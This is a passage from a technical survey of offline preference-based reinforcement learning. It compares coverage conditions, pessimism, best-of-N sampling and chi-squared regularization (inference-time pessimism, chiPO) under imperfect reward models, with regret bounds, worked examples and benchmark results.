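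Theorem 3 shows that some dependence on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is unavoidable for rewards of whole trajectories. In its example, a trajectory that makes up $1/C$ of the data is either slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative, and only comparisons that include it are informative. For large $n$, any algorithm therefore has regret of at least order $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$ on some problem. FREEHAND's upper bound has nearly the same dependence on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $n$.

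### When per-step coverage is enough

The two-step example depends on a peculiarity of its log. No policy that looks only at the current state could produce it, since such a policy would sometimes go left twice or right twice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that per-step coverage suffices, up to powers of $H$, if a policy of this kind collected the data and rewards add up over steps. For any function $f$ with values between −1 and 1, let $f(\tau)$ be its sum along a trajectory. Then, up to a constant,

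$$E_\pi|f(\tau)| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^3\, C_{\mathrm{st}}\; E_\mu[f(\tau)^2]}.$$

With $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$ and 20 steps, the factor is about 126, compared with 1,024 for the root of the per-trajectory ratio in the example above.

Large errors at different steps can cancel in the total, so it is not obvious that such a bound should exist. The proof uses the fact that, given a state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it. The variances of the summed errors before and after the state therefore add. If the total error is almost always small, both sums must be nearly constant among the trajectories through any frequently visited state. States where this fails are rare in the data, and $\pi$ visits them at most $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ times as often. On trajectories that avoid these states, the partial errors combine as they do in the data, so they also cancel under $\pi$.

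Jia and colleagues apply the inequality to a fitted reward from a realizable class, but the inequality doesn't require realizability. It also applies to the approximation error $r^\circ - r^*$ if both rewards are sums over steps. If the class contains only such sums but annotators also care about how the steps fit together, such as whether two paragraphs contradict each other, the error isn't a sum over steps and per-step coverage no longer controls it.

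The inequality helps little for language models. When each action is a token and the state is the text so far, the last state contains almost the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues point out that the per-step coefficient then essentially reduces to the per-trajectory one. The inequality is more useful in robotics, where different sequences of movements can lead to the same position.

Their main bound for preferences applies to maximizing the fitted reward without pessimism, so it needs uniform coverage. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, combine per-step coverage with pessimism. Their algorithm fits a per-step reward and a pessimistic value function together, and its leading regret term is $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi^*)/n}$, up to constants that depend on the preference model. They too assume that the reward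 class contains $r^*$. They also show that efficient learning can depend on the trajectory's reward being the sum of its per-step rewards. If a trajectory instead succeeds only when all its steps succeed, a learner with outcome labels may need exponentially many trajectories in $H$, even when $C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi^*)$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, their lower bound implies that an expected regret below 1/8 requires more than 260,000 trajectories.

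Comparing single actions also avoids the need for per-trajectory coverage. Zhan and colleagues consider annotators who compare two actions in the same state by their long-run value under optimal play. A greedy policy based on the fitted advantages (the differences in long-run value between actions) then performs comparably to the optimal policy without pessimism, provided that near-ties between the best action and others are rare. The data must cover the states and actions of the optimal policy, along with alternative actions in those states. The link function's factor $\kappa$ is also smaller. It is about 485 million if total rewards can reach 20, but 9.5 if advantages never exceed 2. This analysis also assumes realizability, here for the advantage functions.

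### Pessimism without realizability

A short derivation, not a published theorem, gives the regret of FREEHAND when $\mathcal{R}$ does not contain $r^*$. Let $r^\circ$ be the member of $\mathcal{R}$ with the smallest error in reward differences, $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$. The log-likelihood of $r^\circ$ can be lower than that of $\hat r$ by an amount proportional to $n$, while the slack $\zeta$ grows only logarithmically for common classes. The confidence set may therefore exclude $r^\circ$ as $n$ grows.

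Widening the set solves this problem. The KL divergence between two logistic choices is at most one eighth of the squared difference between their reward gaps, so adding slack of about $n\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}^2/8$, plus an allowance for sampling noise, keeps $r^\circ$ in the set. Xie and colleagues similarly size their sets of value functions to include the best approximation. With unlimited data, every reward in the widened set has a root-mean-square gap error of at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}\;\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$. This bound is $1.6\,\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ if gaps never exceed 1 and $8.7\,\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ if they can reach 5.

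The regret still splits into the same two brackets, and the comparator's bracket works as before. But the set now contains $r^\circ$ instead of $r^*$, so the bracket with $\hat\pi$ is at most $V_{r^\circ}(\hat\pi) - V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$. Written out, the bound with unlimited data is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa/2}\;C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon_{\text{diff}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_{\hat\pi}[r^\circ - r^*] - E_\nu[r^\circ - r^*]}_{\text{overrating of the learned policy}}.$$

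With finite data, estimation error adds a term that is also multiplied by the comparator's coefficient. So pessimism gives a single-policy multiplier for estimation error, but not automatically for approximation error, because the data limit $r^\circ - r^*$ only under $\mu$, and $\hat\pi$ may produce trajectories that are rare under $\mu$.

Adding a third response, C, to the example with responses A and B shows the difference. The data distribution, which is also the reference, puts 99% on A, 1% on B and nothing on C. Every reward in the class lies between 0 and 1 and rates B at least 0.2 above A, but can give C any value in that range. With unlimited comparisons, the likelihood leaves only rewards that rate B exactly 0.2 above A. One of these is $r^\circ$, so the set does not need to be widened.

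| Response | Share of data | True reward | True value relative to reference | Values that the confidence set allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.8 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| B | 1% | 0 | −0.792 | 0.198 |
| C | 0% | 0 | −0.792 | −0.802 to 0.998 |

A plain maximizer might choose C, since the likelihood allows the fitted reward to give it a value of 1. The pessimistic learner rejects C because some reward in the set gives it a very low value. It then picks B, as Bellman-consistent pessimism does, and loses 0.8. The comparator's error is only 0.01, but the learned policy is overrated by 0.99. Pessimism doesn't correct this because it protects against errors on which the candidate rewards disagree, and they all agree about B.

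### Bounding the overrating

A worst-case bound on the approximation error removes the multiplier from the overrating, but not from the comparator's error. If $r^\circ$ is within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of $r^*$ on every trajectory, each of the two expectations is at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ in absolute value, so the overrating is at most $2\varepsilon_\infty$. In the example, $\varepsilon_\infty$ is 0.5, and the overrating nearly reaches the limit of 1. The bound requires $r^\circ$ to be the best reward in the worst-case norm and the confidence set to be wide enough to include it.

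The theorem of Ren and Xie has the same structure for errors in the value class. In their bound, apart from estimation and optimization errors, the regret is of the order of

$$\sqrt{H\,C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi^*)}\;\big(\varepsilon_{\text{real}} + \varepsilon_{\text{comp}}\big) + H\,\varepsilon_{\text{real}}.$$

As in Bellman-consistent pessimism, only the realizability error $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is a worst case. Here it is taken over all distributions of states and actions, so it can also appear without a coverage coefficient. There is no corresponding term for error in the reward class, because the theorem assumes that this error is zero.

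*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) discusses this requirement for policies that must satisfy a constraint on a second reward. Its reduction can use nonlinear bounded reward models if suitable uniform error bounds are available. When the reward model is misspecified, these bounds must include the approximation error. Comparisons alone cannot provide such a bound for trajectories missing from the dataset.

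Uniform coverage controls the overrating through an average error. With the data distribution as reference, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

$$E_{\hat\pi}[r^\circ - r^*] - E_\mu[r^\circ - r^*] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C^{\hat\pi} - 1}{2}}\;\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}.$$

In the example, $C^{\hat\pi}$ is 100 and $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.14, so the right-hand side is 0.99, which is exactly how much B is overrated. A guarantee given in advance therefore needs uniform coverage. Pessimism still reduces the effect of estimation error, but this part of the approximation error has the same uniform multiplier as under plain maximization.

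The learner can instead limit $C^{\hat\pi}$ with a constraint or with a penalty such as the χ² divergence. If it considers only policies with a coefficient of at most 2, it can give B a probability of at most 11%, and the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.09. However, it can no longer match a good comparator that lies outside the limit.

The overrating is harmless if it is zero or negative. The derivation works with any member of the confidence set in place of $r^\circ$, so a single reward that does not overrate $\hat\pi$ relative to the reference is enough. The set includes such a reward for C, because the class can lower C without changing A or B, but it includes none for B. A more flexible class can therefore help pessimism even where there are no data, although it also increases the estimation error and may raise the comparator's coefficient. Whether a suitable reward exists for the policy that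 the algorithm outputs depends on $r^*$, and checking this would generally require new comparisons that involve the policy's own responses.

### Evaluating a fixed policy with deep networks

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) allows a reward class that doesn't contain the true reward, but it estimates the value of a given policy rather than finding a good one. It fits the reward with a deep ReLU network, which consists of layers of linear functions with negative values set to zero between layers. It then uses a second network to estimate the policy's long-run value from separate data on transitions.

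Their annotators judge single steps instead of whole trajectories. At each step, the annotator chooses among two state-action pairs and a fixed option whose reward is zero by assumption. The fixed option determines the level of the reward, so the analysis can bound the error in the reward itself. The true reward is a smooth function of $\tilde d$ underlying features, and $\tilde\alpha$ measures its smoothness. With $K$ comparisons per step and a network large enough to approximate such rewards with error $\varepsilon_0$, the expected mean-square error under the preference data is at most of the order of

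$$\varepsilon_0^2 \;+\; \varepsilon_0^{-2\tilde d/\tilde\alpha}\;\frac{\log K}{K}\,\log^3\frac{2}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_0^2$ is the approximation error. A larger network reduces it but has more parameters to estimate, which increases the other term. The network size that best balances the two gives a root-mean-square error of about $K^{-\tilde\alpha/(2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d)}$, up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 comparisons give an error of 0.1 when smoothness and dimension are both 2, and 0.4 when the dimension is 8. The approximation error disappears in the limit only because the network grows with the dataset, and it would remain if the network's size were fixed.

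The value estimate multiplies the reward error by coverage coefficients. For the preference data at one step, the coefficient is the square root of

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{Q}} \frac{E_{\pi}[f]^2}{E_{\mu}[f^2]},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation and $\mu$ the distribution of state-action pairs in the comparisons. The class $\mathcal{Q}$ consists of sums of networks and smooth functions. It is much larger than the set of differences between two rewards in the class, so the coefficient is meant to cover the residual that the network can't represent. Feature coverage for linear rewards leaves that residual out. The coefficient is never larger than the root of the largest density ratio, and it can be much smaller if the two distributions differ only in small regions over which smooth functions average out.

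In the final bound, Li and colleagues sum these coefficients over the steps and add corresponding ones for the transition data, so the two mismatches add rather than multiply. Every coefficient refers only to the policy under evaluation, because the analyst fixes it before seeing the data. Using the estimates to choose among policies would again require uniform coverage. The analysis also assumes that one step of the dynamics turns every function in the value class into a smooth function, so value estimation still requires completeness.

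### Later pessimistic algorithms

Planning against the worst reward in a likelihood set is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on the log-likelihood and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) develops a related algorithm, model-based conservative planning, with a guarantee for the alternating procedure. In each round, the algorithm looks for a reward and a transition model under which the current policy does badly relative to the reference. A penalty keeps both close to the maximum-likelihood models on the logged data. It then shifts the policy towards actions that do well under the pessimistic models.

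Their regret bound assumes that the classes contain the true reward and the true transitions. Its reward term has the comparator's coefficient, but its transition term has an additional coefficient for the policies produced during training, so the guarantee depends on more than the comparator's coverage. The problem with $r^\circ$ also remains when a penalty replaces the confidence set. Without realizability, the pessimistic value of $\hat\pi$ can exceed its true value by the amount that $r^\circ$ overrates $\hat\pi$ plus the penalty on $r^\circ$. The theorem makes the reward penalty's weight proportional to the comparator's coefficient, so the penalty adds another single-policy multiple of the approximation error.

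POWER, the algorithm in *Sail into the Headwind*, also plans against an adversarial reward and subtracts the value of a baseline policy. Adding a weighted entropy term lets it replace the max-min search with a single training objective. Its guarantee has a single-policy coefficient and again requires $r^*$ to be in the class. The paper motivates the method with a three-response problem in which a rare, poor response wins its only comparison by chance. Given enough other comparisons, POWER still finds the best policy, while several common methods put too much weight on the poor response. More comparisons of that response would correct the mistake, so the problem tests protection against estimation error.

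## Best-of-N sampling and χ² regularization with an imperfect reward model

When every reward function in the class is too high for the same rare response, pessimism over the candidate rewards cannot help, but a penalty on the learned policy's coverage can. The penalty limits how much probability the policy moves to rare responses, regardless of their predicted rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse this idea for a developer who already has a reward model $\hat r$ and wants a good response to one prompt. The developer can sample responses from a base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a language model, and look up each one's fitted reward and base probability.

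### A given reward error

For a fixed prompt, the error of the reward model is its root-mean-square error under the base policy:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = E_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(a) - r^*(a))^2\big].$$

The base policy replaces the data distribution, so $C^\pi$ now compares $\pi$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The bounds are the same whether the reward error comes from a small sample, a reward class that cannot represent $r^*$, or the curvature of the logistic loss. They therefore do not require a realizability assumption.

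The floor of $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on any method's regret holds for every comparator coefficient $C \ge 16$ that the base policy allows. To see where such a floor comes from, suppose the responses fall into 100 equally likely groups. The reward model gives every group 0, but the true reward is 0.5 for one group and 0 for the rest, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.05. A comparator that always answers from the good group has a coefficient of 100 and an expected reward of 0.5. The developer cannot tell which group is good, so any method's expected reward is at most 0.005 on average over the 100 possibilities. For at least one of them, its regret is at least 0.495, which is almost $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.5$. A developer who still had the original comparisons might do better, because they could contain information that the reward model has lost.

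### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. A response can win only if it is among the draws, so its probability is at most $N$ times its probability under the base policy. The learned policy's coverage coefficient is therefore at most $N$, and by Cauchy-Schwarz the reward error under that policy is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. A small $N$ keeps this error low, but the draws may then include nothing as good as the comparator's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $N$ is at least of the order of $C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

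$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\,C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

The bound doesn't require uniform coverage, since the developer limits the learned policy's coverage coefficient by choosing $N$. But $N$ also determines how good the candidates are, and no choice serves both purposes well. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and without the logarithm, the two terms of the bound balance at $N = (C/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})^{2/3}$, where the regret is of the order of $C^{1/3}\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, this means 100 draws and a regret of about 0.1, while $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is about 0.03. The ratio between the two grows as the reward model improves, reaching about 15 at $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.0001$.

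A matching lower bound shows that a better analysis cannot improve this rate. For every $N$, there is a problem with a well-covered comparator on which best-of-N has regret of at least order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $N$ is small, the draws contain too little information for best-of-N to compete with the comparator. If $N$ is large, best-of-N finds rare responses that the reward model overrates, and on some problems the regret grows like $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

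The rate improves when the comparator's largest density ratio, $C_\infty^{\pi^*}$, is moderate, because the first term of the bound then falls like $\exp(-N/C_\infty^{\pi^*})$. With $N$ around $C_\infty^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$, the regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C_\infty^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. This bound is linear in the reward error, but the multiplier can be far larger than $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$.

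In the example with responses A and B, B makes up 1% of the draws and the reward model overrates it by 1. Best-of-N returns B whenever at least one draw is B.

| Draws $N$ | Chance of returning B | Fitted reward | Loss against "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The fitted reward keeps rising as $N$ grows, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Even with a perfect reward model, the benefit of more draws grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bounds this benefit when responses are Gaussian vectors and the true reward is linear in the vector. Selecting by the true reward then gives an expected reward at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.0 for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000. The paper also proves that, with an imperfect reward model,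 a suitable pessimistic selection rule does strictly better than best-of-N in this setting.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues propose an algorithm, inference-time pessimism, that separates the number of draws from the strength of regularization. It aims for the policy that maximizes the fitted reward minus a χ² penalty. With the factor of ½ in the definition of the divergence, the objective is

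$$E_\pi[\hat r] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^\pi - 1\big),$$

so the penalty charges directly for the coverage coefficient. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives the solution

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\max\!\left\{\frac{\hat r(a) - \lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio grows linearly with the fitted reward, and responses with a fitted reward below $\lambda$ get probability zero. The algorithm approximates this policy using only draws from the base policy:

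1. Draw $N$ responses and find the value $\hat\lambda$ for which the average of $\max\{(\hat r(a_i) - \hat\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$ over the draws is 1. After sorting the responses by fitted reward, one pass through the list is enough.
2. Draw another $N$ responses and accept each with probability $\max\{(\hat r(a_i) - \hat\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}/M$, where $M = (R_{\max} - \hat\lambda)/\beta$ is the largest weight a response can have.
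3. Return the first accepted response, or a fresh draw from the base policy if the algorithm accepts none.

In the example with A and B and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact constant is $\lambda = 0.702$. The density ratios are $(0.8 - 0.702)/0.1 = 0.98$ for A and $(1 - 0.702)/0.1 = 2.98$ for B. The resulting policy picks B about 3% of the time and loses about 0.024. To sample from it, the algorithm accepts every B and about a third of the A's, so it needs about three draws on average.

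The number of draws $N$ must be at least on the order of $R_{\max}/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor. Beyond that point, more draws only bring the output closer to $\pi_\beta$, and the guarantee holds for every larger $N$. With the best $\beta$, this is roughly $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ draws, or about 320 for $C^{\pi^*} = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. Huang, Block and colleagues show that on some problems, any algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ draws to reach the best possible regret.

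### How the penalty removes the learned policy's coverage

The proof starts from the usual split of the regret into an error under the comparator, an optimization gap and an error under the learned policy. Because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized objective, its fitted reward can be lower than the comparator's only to the extent that its penalty is lower too, so the optimization gap is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C^{\pi^*} - C^{\hat\pi})$. Bounding both errors by Cauchy-Schwarz gives

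$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \frac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi^*} + \Big[\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} - \frac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi}\Big].$$

The learned policy's coverage appears only in the last bracket. There the error grows with the square root of $C^{\hat\pi}$ and the penalty grows linearly, so the penalty eventually wins. The bracket is largest at $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\beta$, and therefore

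$$\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} - \frac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

This holds for any value of $C^{\hat\pi}$, so the analysis requires no assumption about which responses the learned policy favors. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes the total $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which is eight times the lower bound. The algorithm's approximate sampling changes only the constant.

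Approximation error thus also gets a single-policy multiplier. FREEHAND's confidence set gives one for estimation error but can leave approximation error with a uniform multiplier. The bound also needs only a small average error under the base policy, not a small worst-case error $\varepsilon_\infty$. However, the penalty constrains the policy even where the reward model is correct, which can reduce its expected reward by as much as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi^*}$.

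The developer also has to choose $\beta$ without knowing $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ or $C^{\pi^*}$. A value ten times too large or too small raises the bound from $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ to about $6\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. If only the reward error is known, $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is a reasonable choice, but the bound then grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. For $C^{\pi^*} = 100$, this bound is about 60 times the reward error, compared with 20 times for the best $\beta$.

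### Why a KL penalty does not suffice

Most developers penalize the KL divergence instead. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp(\hat r(a)/\beta)$, so the density ratio grows exponentially with the fitted reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the ratio can reach the order of $e^{20}$ (about 485 million). Under a χ² penalty with the same settings, it can be no more than 21. The next table applies both penalties to the example with A and B.

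| $\beta$ | χ²: chance of B | χ²: loss | KL: chance of B | KL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.02 | 6.9% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 0.04 | 36% | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 11% | 0.09 | 99.6% | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |

The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same strength for both penalties, so a single row is weak evidence of how they differ. The difference is clearer as $\beta$ decreases. Halving $\beta$ at most doubles the chance of B in the first four χ² rows, while a small reduction under the KL penalty can take the policy from mostly A to mostly B.

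The difference grows when B is rarer. If one response in a million is B, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.001, and the χ² policy with $\beta = 0.001$ picks B about 0.02% of the time, while the KL policy with the same $\beta$ almost always picks B. A larger $\beta$ would keep the KL policy away from B, but it would make the policy less able to choose between responses of similar quality.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that on some problems no $\beta$ resolves this conflict. They start with the example in which the learner picks the wrong one of two rewards because two responses, each with probability $1/(2n)$, never appeared in the data. If $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\ln n)$, the KL policy puts at least about half its probability on the worthless rare response, so its expected reward is at least about ¼ lower than that of the common response, which is worth ½. A $\beta$ near $1/\ln n$ would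 work well in this example, so they use a more elaborate construction to cover all values of $\beta$.

A mixture of two kinds of prompts shows the conflict. Suppose half of the prompts are like this example, and the other half have two equally common responses whose rewards differ by $1/\ln n$ and which the reward model scores exactly. Any $\beta$ above $1/(2\ln n)$ makes the KL policy choose the worse of these two responses at least 12% of the time. When $n$ is a million, the KL policy's average loss is therefore at least 0.004 for every $\beta$. The χ² policy with $\beta = 0.001$ has an average loss below 0.0001.

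Rejection sampling also requires more draws under KL regularization, on the order of $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, compared with about $R_{\max}/\beta$ under χ² regularization.

### Experiments on mathematics and science questions

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both selection methods on about 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU. A response had a true reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The base policies were small open language models such as Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini. Four existing reward models served as $\hat r$, and the smallest was OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses and ran the selection methods on 50 random subsets of them.

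With OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rises with $N$ and then falls, even though the fitted reward keeps rising. The accuracy of inference-time pessimism rises and then levels off. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, with best-of-N at $N = 8{,}192$ and pessimism at its best $\beta$.

| Base policy and task | Method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
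|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Pessimism | 4.2 | 25.4 | 57.3 | 53.2 |
| | Best-of-N | −12.1 | 22.5 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | Pessimism | 10.3 | 46.2 | 129.6 | 91.4 |
| | Best-of-N | −20.1 | 47.5 | 133.1 | 102.1 |

Standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on GSM8K and 7 to 12 on MATH. Best-of-N performs worse than the base policy with the weakest reward model, while pessimism doesn't, but best-of-N matches or beats pessimism with the strongest reward models. The setup favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but kept $N$ fixed at a large value. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ performs about as well as pessimism.

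Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that their tasks don't show the theoretical advantage of pessimism. When answers are either right or wrong, the optimal policy can be the base policy restricted to correct answers. All of its responses then have the same density ratio relative to the base policy, so $C^{\pi^*}$ equals $C_\infty^{\pi^*}$, and best-of-N has nearly the best possible rate. The researchers expect a larger difference between the methods on tasks with finer grades, such as judging whole proofs. A preliminary test on AlpacaEval-2.0, where a language model compares open-ended answers, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

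The strong results of best-of-N with ARMO-RM also point to a limit of mean-square error as a measure. On one GSM8K prompt, ARMO-RM scored the best-rated correct answer above every incorrect one. Best-of-N with a large enough $N$ then always returns a correct answer, however large the mean-square error is. Pessimism is too cautious in such cases because it guards against overrating that doesn't occur.

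### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the χ² penalty during training. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that a KL-regularized optimal policy reveals its reward, since $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. χPO replaces the logarithm with

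$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad r(x,a) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

and then maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices over the policy class $\Pi$, clipping extreme reward differences. The linear part of $\phi$ corresponds to a χ² penalty and the logarithm to a KL penalty. The logarithm is there for a technical reason. Under a pure χ² penalty the optimal policy can give some responses probability zero, and their rewards are then impossible to recover from the policy. Any positive weight on the KL part up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

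The main theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the policy that is optimal for $r^*$ under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that no policy in $\Pi$ implies a reward gap above $V_{\max}$. For the best $\beta$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is then at most of the order of

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The exponential factor, which again comes from the logistic function, is about 7 for $R_{\max} = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R_{\max} = 5$. The proof shows that the learned policy maximizes the mixed-penalty objective for the reward that the policy itself implies. The penalty therefore cancels the learned policy's coverage, as in inference-time pessimism.

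The theorem uses realizability only to bound the error of the implied reward, which must shrink as $n$ grows. In a misspecified class, this error never falls below some positive level. The cancellation still works, but the recommended $\beta$ eventually becomes too small, because it falls like $1/\sqrt n$ while controlling the term $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/(2\beta)$ requires $\beta$ to stay proportional to the error. For the reward model that overrates B, a χ² penalty with $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ has $\beta = 0.002$ at 250,000 comparisons, and the policy always picks B. More data would make the policy worse here, as it does when the confidence ellipsoid for a misspecified linear reward shrinks to a point.

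The single-policy guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no reward can represent such a cycle. The usual goal then is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with density ratios of at most 2, but every algorithm falls short of the goal by a constant amount on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

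The table compares χPO with DPO for training a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the method's summary to a baseline's, averaged over three training runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
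| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally with the usual settings for DPO, shown in the first row. DPO gets much worse with longer training or a weaker penalty, while χPO changes far less. The experiment doesn't vary the reward class or the data coverage, so it doesn't separate approximation error from estimation error.

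### Regret on the regularized objective

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 include the KL penalty in the objective, measuring regret on $J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ relative to the policy that maximizes it. Because this objective is curved and has a smooth maximum, a small reward error shifts the policy only slightly away from that maximum, and the regret is on the order of the squared error.

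In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) use this to show that a pessimistic learner can come within $\tau$ of the optimum with a number of samples proportional to $1/\tau$, rather than the $1/\tau^2$ required for ordinary regret. The data need to cover only the comparator, and their lower bound shows that the sample size must grow in proportion to the comparator's largest density ratio. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same rate, also with pessimism, for a KL penalty with the two distributions swapped. According to its review of earlier work, methods without pessimism reach this rate for the usual KL penalty only under uniform coverage or with a factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

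For penalties with stronger curvature, such as χ², Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. Their theorem assumes a realizable reward class, but a short argument for the χ² penalty works without that assumption. Let $d$ be the root-mean-square difference, under the base policy, between the density ratios of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. By the curvature of the penalty, $\pi^*$ scores at least $\beta d^2/2$ below $\hat\pi$ on the fitted objective. Replacing the fitted reward with the true one changes this difference by at most $d\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The regret on the regularized objective is therefore at most

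$$d\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} - \frac{\beta}{2}d^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

No coverage coefficient appears, because the objective already charges the comparator for its coverage. Converting back to plain reward restores it:

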